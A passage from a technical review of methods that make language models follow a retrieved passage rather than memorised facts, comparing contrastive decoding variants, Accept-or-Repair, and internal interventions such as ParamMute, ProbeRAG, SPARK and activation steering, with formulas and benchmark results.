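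Wang and colleagues compared the rankings of the 20 most probable tokens at each step before and after CAD. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.56 on NQ-Swap and 0.57 on passages they edited to agree with the model's answers. CAD therefore reordered the tokens about as much when there was no conflict. Most such changes are harmless because greedy decoding uses only the top token. But *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) explains that a small shift can change one top token, and every later token is then generated from different preceding text.

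CAD is particularly prone to distorting the decision to stop. Jiang and colleagues found that CAD at α = 1 cut Qwen2.5-7B's answers short, so that "Greenland shark" became "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander". Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that the model has just written "Greenland". The probability that it continues with "shark" is 99.9% without the passage and 98% with it. The probability that it stops is 0.01% without the passage and 1% with it. Stopping is unlikely in both cases, but the passage makes it 100 times as likely. Stopping therefore scores 0.01 × 100 = 1, while "shark" scores 0.96, so the answer ends at "Greenland".

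Jiang and colleagues attribute the early stops to the high probability that Qwen assigns to stopping even without the passage. But under the formula, a high probability without the passage lowers a token's score. The passage must have made stopping more likely relative to continuing, and their mathematical result gives the same condition.

Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it correctly began with "Sudan" but then copied the rest of the sentence from the passage. Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores or scraps of website text, because a token with a tiny closed-book probability can have a very large ratio of with-passage to closed-book probability. CAD scored below ordinary greedy decoding on every dataset in these 2026 tests.

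CAD can also amplify the wrong part of a relevant passage. Wang and colleagues asked how many steps the CN Tower has and supplied an article that gave the number. The output described a police officer who had climbed the stairs in under eight minutes and a Paralympic champion who had gone up in a special wheelchair. Those details are distinctive to the article, so they have high PMI with it, but they don't answer the question. A similar error appears in a notebook in Shi and colleagues' code, where a small Gemma model is given a text set in 2027 in which Argentina has won four World Cups, the last in 2026. With ordinary decoding, the model answered three. With CAD at α = 0.5, it answered four, as the text supports, but added that Argentina had won the 2027 World Cup. This was a single random sample, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

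A plausibility filter removes some of these errors. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds one to classifier-free guidance to exclude tokens that have a very low probability under the full prompt, however high their ratio. Shi and colleagues' code includes an optional filter for improbable tokens, but it is off by default. A filter that dropped every token less than a tenth as probable as the top one would prevent the early stop after "Greenland" and most of the stray underscores. It would not fix Llama's "Sudan", where stopping and continuing could both be plausible, or affect the choice between "Two" and "Three".

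## Deciding when and how strongly to adjust decoding

CAD applies one contrast strength to every token, including the many on which the model's memory and the passage already agree. Several later methods recalculate the strength at each step, and differ mainly in what they treat as a sign of conflict.

### Signals that set the strength

AdaCAD, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed, sets α to the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's two predictions. This divergence measures how far each prediction lies from their average, m:

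α = ½ Σ p_without(v) · log₂[p_without(v) / m(v)] + ½ Σ p_with(v) · log₂[p_with(v) / m(v)]

The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose the model gives "Two" a probability of 95% without the World Cup passage and 55% with it, and gives "Three" the rest. The divergence is 0.17, above the strength of 0.07 needed to change the answer to "Three", so AdaCAD corrects the error. But AdaCAD amplifies a passage very little when the passage barely changes the model's predictions. In the earlier example, the passage lowered "Two" only from 70% to 55%. The divergence is 0.02, far below the 0.31 needed, so AdaCAD still outputs "Two".

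Wang and colleagues' results show a similarly cautious adjustment. On NQ-Swap, Llama-3-70B scored 51.6% with ordinary decoding, 79.6% with CAD and 62.8% with AdaCAD. On passages edited to agree with the model's own answers, the scores were 88.2%, 64.0% and 86.4%, respectively. AdaCAD thus kept two-fifths of CAD's gain on NQ-Swap and avoided nearly all of its loss on the edited passages. For summaries, where the divergence tends to be low at the start, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3.

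*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes COIECD, which looks for individual tokens that signal a conflict. It assumes that when a model writes naturally, each token's surprise is close to the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the average surprise under that prediction. For each candidate token, the method takes the surprise with the passage, −log p_with(v), and subtracts the entropy of the closed-book prediction. Tokens count as conflicting if this difference falls outside a certain band. With α at 1, conflicting tokens receive CAD's score, and all others keep their ordinary score.

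The published formulas are simpler than this description. They apply softmax to the differences, and the entropy cancels because it is the same for every token. The default band then marks a token as conflicting if its probability with the passage is more than a quarter of the top token's, provided that at least two tokens meet this condition. The least probable tokens in the vocabulary are also marked, but they are almost never chosen. COIECD therefore applies CAD when more than one token is fairly probable, whatever the reason, and changes nothing when memory favors one token so strongly that no other reaches the threshold.

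In Yuan and colleagues' tests, this selectivity helped a model that CAD harmed. On Natural Questions, the smaller FLAN-T5 scored 46.0% with ordinary decoding, 38.9% with CAD and 48.8% with COIECD. Wang and colleagues later found that, with Llama-3-70B, COIECD did slightly worse than ordinary decoding, both on NQ-Swap and on passages that agreed with the model.

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine three signals. D is the Rényi divergence, another measure of the difference between the predictions, set here to be sensitive to improbable tokens. ΔH is the amount by which the passage lowers the model's entropy. The third signal, *g*, is the gap between the two most probable tokens once the model has the passage. Together they determine a weight λ for the prediction with the passage, and the closed-book prediction gets 1 − λ. With the default settings, the published formula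 simplifies to:

λ = sigmoid(5 · log g − D − ΔH)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The minus signs mean that a larger conflict gives the passage less weight, although the paper's text describes the opposite. Because λ can't exceed 1, the formula can never give the passage more weight than ordinary decoding does.

The published formula therefore can't explain the reported gains, such as a rise from 47.8% to 79.2% for Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap. Jiang and colleagues found that the released code instead fixes λ at 0.5 and adds a CAD-style bonus, which amounts to CAD with α at 0.5. On their benchmark, CoCoA's scores were identical to those of CAD at that strength for Llama-2-13B, but much lower for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, a gap the fixed setting doesn't explain. The improvements on ordinary passages didn't recur in their tests either. Khandelwal and colleagues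 report that CoCoA raised Llama-3-8B from 44.6% to 49.3% on Natural Questions, while Jiang and colleagues measured a fall from 31.6% to 22.2%.

### One formula for all of these methods

Jiang and colleagues show that each of these methods chooses tokens from the same family of predictions:

q(v) ∝ p_without(v)^(1−τ) × p_with(v)^τ

The number τ (tau) says where a method stands between memory and passage, or how far beyond the passage it goes.

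| Method | τ |
|---|---|
| Closed-book answer | 0 |
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 1 |
| CAD | 1 + α |
| AdaCAD | 1 to 2, depending on the divergence |
| COIECD | α for some tokens and 1 + α for others |
| CoCoA, published formula | 0 to 1 |
| CoCoA, released code | 1.5 |

The formula blends the predictions made with and without the passage when the weight is between 0 and 1. Above 1, the exponent on the prediction made without the passage becomes negative, which pushes the output away from that prediction.

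To see when the choice between two tokens reverses, let L be the log odds of the right token against the wrong one. Taking the logarithm of q for each token and subtracting removes the scaling constant and leaves a straight line:

L(τ) = (1 − τ) · L_without + τ · L_with

The line crosses zero at this threshold:

τ* = −L_without / (L_with − L_without)

Since τ is 1 + α for CAD, this formula generalizes the earlier reversal formula to include blends. In the rows below, the second is the World Cup example and the last is the case in which CAD spoiled an answer that both sources supported. The log odds in the other rows are invented.

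| Situation | L without passage | L with passage | Right token wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory wrong, passage already prevails | −0.85 | 0.40 | τ is above 0.68 |
| Memory wrong and still prevails | −0.85 | −0.20 | τ is above 1.31 |
| Memory wrong, passage misread | −0.85 | −1.20 | never, for positive τ |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 0.85 | −0.40 | τ is below 0.68 |
| Both right, passage weakens the answer | 2.94 | 1.39 | τ is below 1.89 |

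Jiang and colleagues state that in correction, where memory is wrong and the passage is right, the threshold always lies between 0 and 1. This follows from their definition, which assumes that the passage already makes the right token win, so ordinary decoding succeeds. CAD is meant for the case in the row below, where the token from memory still wins and switching to the passage's token requires τ above 1. The paper later states that correction calls for τ above 1, which is true only of that case.

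The first and fourth rows have the same log odds with the signs reversed, but they need opposite settings. No fixed τ suits both, and a method can't distinguish them by the size of the disagreement, so it needs other evidence of which source is right.

### Running on, stopping early and degenerate text

The same linear relationship applies to the choice between continuing an answer and ending it. A τ above 1 further increases the odds of whichever option the passage makes more likely, which explains both the run-on answers and the early stops described in the previous section.

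A similar calculation shows how Mistral-7B could produce its rows of underscores. Suppose an underscore has a probability of 0.0001 with the passage and 0.000000001 without it. At τ = 2, its score is 0.0001² / 0.000000001, or 10. A correct token with a probability of 0.9 in both predictions scores 0.9² / 0.9, or 0.9, so the underscore ranks above it.

These failures lower accuracy even when memory and passage are both right. On such questions, raising τ from 0.75 to 2 cut exact-match accuracy from 82% to 21% for Llama-3-8B, from 87% to 36% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 25% for Mistral-7B. AdaCAD should largely prevent the underscores, because it sets the strength close to zero when the two predictions are nearly identical. On these questions, it did about as well as ordinary decoding with Mistral but still lost 16 points with Llama.

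### Testing correction, resistance and agreement

Jiang and colleagues took those figures from TriState-Bench, which they built to test decoding methods on both correct and incorrect passages. It contains 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact has three versions of a question, along with one passage supporting the true answer and another supporting a similar but false answer.

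The benchmark sorts the facts separately for each model, in three steps:

1. The model answers all three versions without a passage, first with greedy decoding and then several times with sampling.
2. If it is consistently right on all three, its memory counts as right. If it is consistently wrong on all three, its memory counts as wrong. The benchmark drops everything in between.
3. Each model then gets 400 questions per state. Correction pairs wrong memory with a true passage, resistance pairs right memory with a false passage, and agreement pairs right memory with a true passage.

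In one resistance question, the model must name the first US president after reading a passage that names John Adams. The expected answer is George Washington, so the benchmark rewards true answers even when the passage contradicts them, and a strict context-only system should score near zero on resistance. The benchmark also leaves out passages that don't contain an answer and facts the model is unsure about.

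### Using confidence to choose a source

Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), from the same paper, can raise or lower τ. At each token it computes the divergence *s*, as AdaCAD does, and compares the highest token probability with the passage to the highest without it. If the one with the passage is higher, τ is 1 + *s*. Otherwise, τ is 1 − *s*, which moves the output towards memory.

The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent for two base models, meaning models without training to follow instructions.

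| Model | Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAD, α = 1 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | AdaCAD | 51.5 | 3.3 | 48.5 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | ARR | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAD, α = 1 | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
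| Qwen2.5-7B | AdaCAD | 81.3 | 0.8 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARR | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 | 48.4 |

ARR improved Llama's scores in every column. It also balanced resistance and correction better than any fixed blend. Holding τ at 0.5, for example, gave 42.5% on resistance but only 40.8% on correction. Even with ARR, the false passages still misled Llama on most of the resistance questions, since it answered 91.5% of them correctly without any passage. Most of ARR's benefit comes from choosing which direction to move τ. With Qwen, a version that always moved τ by 0.5 still beat ordinary decoding on the benchmark as a whole, though by only one point.

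Adjusting decoding lowered Qwen's score on Natural Questions by 12 points when the passages supported the right answer. Jiang and colleagues report an average loss of only 1.4 points across four standard datasets, but that average includes a gain of almost six points on TriviaQA. They tested eight models, including four instruction-tuned ones, and ARR lowered the Natural Questions scores of seven.

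The likely reason is that ARR treats confidence as a sign of truth, although a model can be highly confident in a fact that has since changed. In the World Cup example, the model gives "Two" a probability of 70% without the passage and gives no answer more than 55% with it, so ARR moves towards the outdated answer. It would do the same in the case that AdaCAD corrected, where the model's initial confidence was 95%.

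*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* also chooses between the two predictions but sets stricter conditions for using memory. It copies the closed-book token only when the two predictions are similar and one token is clearly the most likely in the closed-book prediction. Otherwise it decodes normally with the passage, or uses a contrastive method if no token is clearly the most likely in that prediction. The contrastive method produced only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing it hardly changed accuracy on a small sample, so the gains over CAD came mostly from not contrasting. Intent-Guided Decoding and TrustMargin also try to choose between memory and passage, but they belong with the methods for handling wrong passages.

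### Accept-or-Repair

A system with a strict policy doesn't need to know which source is true. It needs to know whether the passage supports the answer, and for short answers a program can often check that by searching the text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, published in October, use such a search to decide whether to apply contrastive decoding at all. For each question, Accept-or-Repair works as follows:

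1. Sample an answer in the ordinary way. If it passes the support test, return it unchanged.
2. If it fails, sample a closed-book answer, which shows what the model remembers.
3. Generate a replacement with CAD at α = 1. Return it if it passes the support test and the memory veto.
4. If it doesn't, generate another with Instructive Decoding, a variant of CAD whose contrasting prompt keeps the passage but tells the model to ignore it. Apply the same two checks.
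5. If neither replacement passes both checks, return the first one that the veto allows. If there is none, return the original answer.

The support test lowercases the answer and the passage, drops punctuation and articles, and checks whether the answer appears in the passage as an unbroken run of whole words. "Yes" and "no" pass automatically. A multiple-choice answer passes if the passage contains the text of the chosen option and of no other option.

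The memory veto rejects a replacement that repeats the closed-book answer if the passage doesn't contain that answer. For multiple-choice questions, it removes the remembered option from the choices if the passage's wording matches another option better.

Two examples with edited passages illustrate the procedure. Qwen3-8B was asked when Ireland gained independence from England and answered 1922, but the passage gave 1971. The test rejected 1922, CAD produced 1971, and the system returned it. Llama-3.1-8B was asked who voices Hiccup in *How to Train Your Dragon 2* and answered Jay Baruchel, whom the passage didn't mention. CAD produced the same answer, so the system tried Instructive Decoding, which produced the passage's answer, Neal Dahlen.

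Lee and colleagues compared the procedure with eight baselines on six instruction-tuned models. The counterfactual tests were NQ-Swap and FaithEval, and the ordinary ones were the unedited NQ-Swap passages, SQuAD and HotpotQA. They scored free-form answers by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. The table shows the change in score, in points, and the number of tokens processed, both relative to ordinary sampling.

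| Method | Counterfactual passages | Ordinary passages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18 |
| AdaCAD | +3.2 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
| COIECD | +7.7 | −1.9 | 1.18 |
| No-Worse CAD | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
| CAD with another question's passage as the contrast | +5.8 | −0.3 | 2.00 |
| Instructive Decoding | +5.8 | 0.0 | 2.01 |
| Strict prompt | +2.2 | 0.0 | 1.03 |
| Strict prompt with CAD | +9.6 | −3.6 | 1.21 |
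| Accept-or-Repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71 |

COIECD nearly ties with CAD because Lee and colleagues' tuning chose α = 2 for it. At that value, COIECD's formula applies CAD at α = 1 even to tokens it classifies as free of conflict.

The support test does most to protect answers on ordinary passages. It accepted 83.6% of the initial answers on these passages, and CAD would have lowered the score on the accepted answers by 4.1 points. CAD turned 12.2% of correct initial answers on ordinary passages into errors, compared with 2.7% for sampling again. Accept-or-Repair did so for 4 answers out of 24,639. In one case, the right answer, "Ghana", appeared in the passage only as part of "Ghanaian".

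The test can also be added to any other decoding method. When CAD replaced only the unsupported answers, its score on ordinary passages rose from 72.6 to 76.0, compared with 74.7 for ordinary sampling. Its score on counterfactual passages stayed about the same.

The support test, a plain text search, also found memorised answers better than the model's own judgement did. On NQ-Swap, it flagged 99.5% of the initial answers that repeated the answer from the unedited passage. Ranking answers by the model's confidence, or asking the model whether the passage supported its answer, caught only 54% to 55% of them when flagging the same number of answers.

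On FaithEval, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 80.4%, but applying the veto to ordinary sampling, without contrastive decoding, raised it to 74.5%. Removing the remembered option is bound to help when every passage contradicts what most people know. The gain on NQ-Swap was 8.3 points. On ordinary passages, the gain fell from 2.3 points to 0.6 when any reply containing the right answer counted, and to 0.3 when a language model judged the answers. Most of the 2.3-point gain therefore seems to come from wording closer to the reference rather than from more correct answers.

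The method also requires the answer to appear in the passage, so it doesn't work for paraphrases, totals that the model must calculate or conclusions drawn from several sentences. For one-sentence answers, Lee and colleagues required every content word that wasn't in the question to appear in the passage, and accuracy on NQ-Swap rose from 64.9% to 73.3%. They did not extend the test to longer answers.

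Refusals need special treatment because "unknown" will rarely appear in the passage. The published procedure would reject a correct refusal and try to replace it, possibly with an unsupported answer. A strict system should accept its refusal phrase in step 1 and could use the same phrase in step 5 when nothing passes. Lee and colleagues tested neither change, since all their passages contained an answer.

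Part of the method works through an ordinary chat interface, without access to token probabilities. When Lee and colleagues drew the replacements by sampling again with a strict prompt, the gain on NQ-Swap fell from 8.3 points to 4.2, but the overall average was still above every baseline.

### Why two tests of CAD disagree

Jiang and colleagues found that CAD more than halved Llama-3-8B's score on Natural Questions, while Lee and colleagues found that it lowered scores by an average of 2.1 points on ordinary passages. Both groups used α = 1. The table shows percentage scores for ordinary decoding and CAD on Natural Questions passages.

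| Test | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, base | 31.6 → 14.8 | 47.7 → 30.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 31.1 → 21.2 | 50.8 → 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, base | 44.6 → 36.0 | not reported |
| Lee and colleagues, six instruction-tuned models | not reported | 76.0 → 72.5 |

Some of the gap comes from averaging. In Lee and colleagues' test, CAD lowered scores by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 2.7 on HotpotQA, but did not lower them on SQuAD. Instruction tuning accounts for more of it. In Jiang and colleagues' results, it reduced Llama's drop from 17 points to 10, and the drops for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B shrank even more. A model trained to give a short answer and stop is probably less likely to run on or break off when its decoding is adjusted.

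Llama's loss is about the same whether measured by exact match or F1, for both the base and the tuned version. Exact match is unsuitable for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B because the model replies in full sentences. With ordinary decoding on TriState-Bench, it scored 1.3% by exact match and 21.0% by F1, so only F1 can rank the methods there.

Differences in prompts and question selection probably explain much of the remaining gap between results. Wang and colleagues tested the same base model as Jiang and colleagues, with the same metric and the same α, yet their score with ordinary decoding was 13 points higher, and CAD lowered it by half as much. Lee and colleagues asked for "a few words at most" and used only questions whose answer was a name, date or similar item. Their models scored much higher with ordinary decoding.

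A smaller α would have removed almost all of the loss in Lee and colleagues' main test while keeping most of the gain. At α = 0.5, CAD gained 5.9 points on counterfactual passages and lost 0.1 on ordinary ones. At α = 2, it gained 8.0 and lost 7.7. They chose α = 1 because its average on their development questions was nearly equal to that of 0.5 and it was the recommended value.

Lowering α doesn't prevent accuracy loss in every model, though. For the base Llama-3-8B, even α = 0.25 cut agreement accuracy from 64.8% to 41.5%, while the base Mistral-7B gained a point at that setting. When Lee and colleagues switched to greedy decoding on four instruction-tuned models, two of which were not in the main test, CAD at α = 0.5 lost 3.4 points on ordinary passages. Engineers using CAD should therefore tune α with the same model, prompt and sampling settings as the final system, and apply CAD only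 to answers that fail a support test.

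## Reducing the influence of memory inside the network

Decoding methods adjust the logits after the network has combined its memory with the passage. Internal methods act earlier, usually by weakening the parts of the network that supply memorised facts. The main risk is that this also impairs other functions of those parts, such as recalling facts the passage doesn't contradict.

### How memory and passage reach the answer

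A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, represents each token as a long vector called a hidden state. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B), and each layer adds to it twice. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens, so it can carry "Taiwan" from the edited World War I passage to the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward part works on one token at a time. It compares the hidden state x with thousands of stored patterns k_j, and each pattern that matches contributes a stored vector v_j:

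FFN(x) = Σ a_j · v_j, where a_j = σ(x · k_j)

The function σ turns each match into an activation a_j, which sets how much of v_j to add. The patterns and vectors are learned during training, so researchers expect to find most memorised facts in them.

Unfaithful answers can arise because some attention units fail to carry the passage forward, or because some feed-forward layers overwrite it with memorised facts. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments that found both. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) suggests that attention also helps deliver memorised answers, so the two roles are only partly separate. Minder, Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to follow either the passage or its memory on request, then copied only the attention outputs from one prompt into another. Copying them at layers 12 to 16 switched the model from one source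 to the other. The memorised answer and the passage's answer entered at different sets of layers, though both depended on layer 24.

### ParamMute

In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) switch off the feed-forward layers that they associate with unfaithful answers. They first built a test, CoFaithfulQA, from six existing question sets. A model answered each question five times without a passage, and they kept the question only if the same answer came up at least three times. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then compared that answer with the passage. They counted a conflict only if both models identified one. Human annotators agreed with about 90% of a sample of these judgements. The test has about 7,300 or 8,200 conflicts, depending on which of the paper's two counts for Natural Questions is right.

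The passages are unedited and the model's memory is wrong, so CoFaithfulQA measures correction without rewarding a model for repeating falsehoods.

The method has four steps:

1. For each feed-forward layer, calculate the share of activations above zero, averaged over the tokens of an answer.
2. Subtract the average for answers that agree with the passage from the average for answers that contradict it. In Llama-3-8B, the gap was largest in layers 20 to 29.
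3. Set the activations to zero in the eight layers with the largest gaps. Attention in those layers still works.
4. Fine-tune the weakened model on 32,580 questions with passages.

The fine-tuning minimises this loss, where y* is the right answer:

loss = ½ · [−log p(y* | c, x)] + ½ · max(0, γ − log p(y* | c, x) + log p(y* | x))

The left-hand term rewards the correct answer when the passage is present. The right-hand term reaches zero only when the passage makes that answer at least e^γ times as probable as it is without the passage. Huang and colleagues raise γ from 1 to 5 during training, so the required factor grows from about 3 to 148. A model can meet that target by using the passage better or by forgetting the correct answer, which lowers the answer's probability without the passage.

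The table gives averages for Llama-3-8B over the six parts of CoFaithfulQA, in percent. Context-DPO is a method that trains on preference pairs.

| Method | Gave the passage's answer | Gave the memorised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Opinion-based and instructed prompt | 55.6 | 7.9 |
| COIECD | 62.8 | 10.3 |
| Context-DPO | 65.6 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.8 | 6.8 |
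| ParamMute's training without suppression | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| ParamMute with eight random layers suppressed | 67.7 | 7.2 |
| ParamMute | 69.5 | 6.2 |

Training alone produced the whole increase in answers taken from the passage, and suppressing layers lowered the share of memorised answers by a further 0.8 points. The choice of layers mattered, since suppressing random layers made the model worse at reading the passage without reducing its use of memory. Suppressing ten or more layers also sharply reduced the share of answers taken from the passage.

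On ConFiQA's counterfactual passages, the share of passage answers rose from 15.2% to 69.8%. That looks far more impressive, but ordinary fine-tuning reached 67.1%.

### What else suppression removes

Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. Without a passage, the perplexity of the right answer was 28 for the original model and 262 after suppression. After the training step, it was too large to plot. The model's usual answer to these questions was wrong, and suppression made the right answer harder to recall as well as removing the wrong belief.

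Suppression alone also made the model worse at reading the passage, raising the perplexity of the right answer from 7 to 47 when the passage was present. Only the training lowered it, to 1.6. The loss of closed-book knowledge might be acceptable in a strict system, but not in a truth-seeking one or in an assistant that also answers questions without documents.

The evidence that these layers cause unfaithful answers is also weaker than it appears. Suppressing them made the contradicting answers less probable, but general damage to the model could do the same. Answers that agreed with the passage could help separate these explanations, but the paper reports in one paragraph that suppression made them more probable and in another that it made them slightly less probable. The labels in CoFaithfulQA also describe closed-book answers, so higher activity in a layer for contradicting answers may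 reflect faulty recall rather than a model ignoring a passage it has read.

### Detecting a conflict in the hidden states

A system can look for the particular sentences that contradict the model's memory instead of suppressing that memory everywhere. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. They report that these states are linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary could divide those of statements that agree with the model's knowledge from those of statements that conflict with it. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the states and a measure of divergence that tends to rise in deeper layers. The probe is a three-layer neural network that can draw curved boundaries, so its accuracy doesn't show that a flat one would be enough.

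Gao and colleagues trained the probe on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts and altered versions of them. The frozen language model processes each statement, and the probe learns to label the original "aligned" and the altered version "conflicting". For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy was 97.3% on held-out MQuAKE statements and 82% to 88% on three question-answering benchmarks. However, the probe may have learned to recognise false or unlikely statements in general. A good test of this would be a true passage that contradicts an outdated memory, as in the World Cup example.

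The full system, ProbeRAG, uses the probe as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the passage into single-fact sentences, and an embedding model keeps the ten closest to the question.
2. The language model reads each sentence, and the probe marks those it considers conflicting with a pair of tags.
3. The model answers from the tagged sentences, after fine-tuning that taught it to attend to them.

The fine-tuning loss gives a weight of 0.9 to predicting the right answer and 0.1 to an attention penalty. The penalty is the average of 1 minus the attention weight from later tokens to tagged tokens. Accuracy was highest at penalty weights of 0.1 to 0.3 and fell at larger weights, probably because the model also needs to attend to the question and the other sentences.

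The table shows exact-match accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, with the three parts of ConFiQA averaged. CANOE is a reinforcement-learning method.

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA | SQuAD, with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 53.1 | 37.6 | 46.0 |
| FaithfulRAG | 49.1 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| AdaCAD | 47.7 | 41.0 | 51.2 |
| Context-DPO | 53.7 | 70.4 | 45.8 |
| ParamMute | 56.2 | 65.1 | 48.5 |
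| CANOE | 56.3 | 74.8 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 88.8 | 53.3 |

Gao and colleagues trained ProbeRAG, Context-DPO, ParamMute and CANOE on other ConFiQA questions, which gives these methods an advantage over prompting and decoding in the ConFiQA column. Fine-tuning on the split-up passages reached 81.9% on ConFiQA even without the probe. FaithEval is a fairer test of the probe, and removing the probe cut the score there from 64.4% to 47.6%, below the plain prompt. A probe with random predictions didn't help either, while more accurate probes led to better answers.

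ProbeRAG does not always outperform other methods. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 55.7% on SQuAD, while AdaCAD scored 67.4%. Context-DPO left Qwen3-8B's scores almost unchanged on every benchmark, which suggests that its training had barely taken effect, so the comparison with it is weak evidence about preference training.

### SPARK

ParamMute weakens the same layers for every question. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, add a small gate to every feed-forward layer, which sets the layer's strength afresh for each token:

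strength = 2 · sigmoid(w · h + b)

The gate multiplies the layer's output by a strength value before the output is added to the hidden state h. A value below 1 weakens the layer and a value above 1 strengthens it. The gate's parameters, w and b, start at zero, which gives a strength of exactly 1, so the model initially behaves as it did without the gates. Reinforcement learning then adjusts only the gates, which have about 131,000 parameters in total for Llama-3.1-8B.

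The paper trains a system to give the correct answer even when the passage contradicts it, despite the word "faithful" in the title. In about half of the training examples, the model's memory is right and the passage is misleading, and the model is rewarded for giving the memorised answer. The prompt also warns that the background information may be wrong. The results for Qwen3-8B, measured in F1 averaged over six question sets, reflect this approach.

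| Memory | Passage | Original model | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.8 | 85.5 |
| Right | Misleading | 40.5 | 52.0 |
| Wrong | Right | 66.1 | 66.1 |

SPARK made the model better at resisting misleading passages but no better at correction, the case that ParamMute targets. Many of the "misleading" passages just don't contain the answer. For example, one question asks which club at Old Trafford Joe Ford played for, but the passage describes Peter Ford, who played elsewhere. The original Qwen3-1.7B replied "Unknown", which would be right under a strict policy of answering only from the passage, but the test accepts only "Manchester United".

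On standard passages, SPARK raised the average from 56.0 to 67.0 for Qwen3-1.7B but only from 75.1 to 75.9 for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues tested the components on three question sets. The smaller model kept more than half of its gain when they rewarded only the required answer format. It lost nearly all of the gain when the gates ignored the input, which supports adjusting the layers for each input.

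SPARK does much less damage to general knowledge than full fine-tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, SPARK lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 74.8% to 74.7% and Qwen3-1.7B's from 60.2% to 59.0%, while full fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's score by 5.1 points. Setting every gate to 1 restores the original model.

*CoRect* (2026) requires no training. It locates the layers that override the passage and corrects their hidden states, which takes several passes through the model. In Li and colleagues' tests on standard passages, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 56.0 to 60.8 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 75.1 to 61.0.

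### An adjustable setting

Minder and colleagues found a way to turn reliance on the passage up or down with one number. They used pairs of prompts with the same passage and question but opposite instructions, such as "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context". From these, they learned a single direction u in the hidden state after layer 16 such that swapping the component along u between the two prompts also swapped the answers. At the time of use, the instruction is unnecessary. The program replaces the component with a fixed value s:

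h_new = h − (u · h) u + s · u

Given the passage "The capital of France is London", the model should answer "London" when s = 6 and "Paris" when s = −6. In the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, both settings gave the right answer for 83% of questions, compared with 95% for written instructions. In the ordinary instruction-tuned version, the same direction achieved 73%, well above written instructions. The method worked less well when the passage changed only one step of a calculation and the model had to work out the rest.

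Choosing the steering layer and strength takes some trial and error. *REAL* (2025) found useful layers at 5, 11 and 12 in Llama-3-8B, in addition to layers 13 to 16, which an earlier method used. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that engineers usually tune the strength ad hoc, and that too little has no effect while too much degrades the model.

### Whether a layer or direction carries over

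Minder and colleagues' direction worked across versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but they had to learn new directions for Gemma-2 and Mistral. ParamMute improved all nine Llama and Qwen models that Huang and colleagues tested, increasing answers that followed the passage by 3 to 14 points on CoFaithfulQA. They trained each model separately, so this suggests that the method works across these models, but not that the same layers would work in each.

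*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) found that models followed confident statements, such as "The grass is definitely purple", far more often than hedged ones, such as "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". The researchers found the direction in the models' activations that separated the two styles in true passages, then swapped the components along it between confident and hedged versions of false passages. Swapping at eight layers reproduced 68% of the difference in behaviour for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B. Random directions had almost no effect, so how confidently a passage is worded appears to influence whether the models follow it or rely on memory.

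But when Shih and colleagues applied the direction from colour questions to questions about what objects are made of, it closed only 9% of the gap in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 57% for a direction learned on the material questions. In another test, on questions about states and countries, a direction from one set identified confident wording in the other almost perfectly, yet changing it barely affected the answers. That test altered only one layer at a time, which may explain part of the failure. Even so, an accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe detects. ProbeRAG doesn't rely on that assumption because it uses the probe only to decide which sentences to tag.

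### Access and cost

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| ParamMute | Measure activations, then fine-tune | None |
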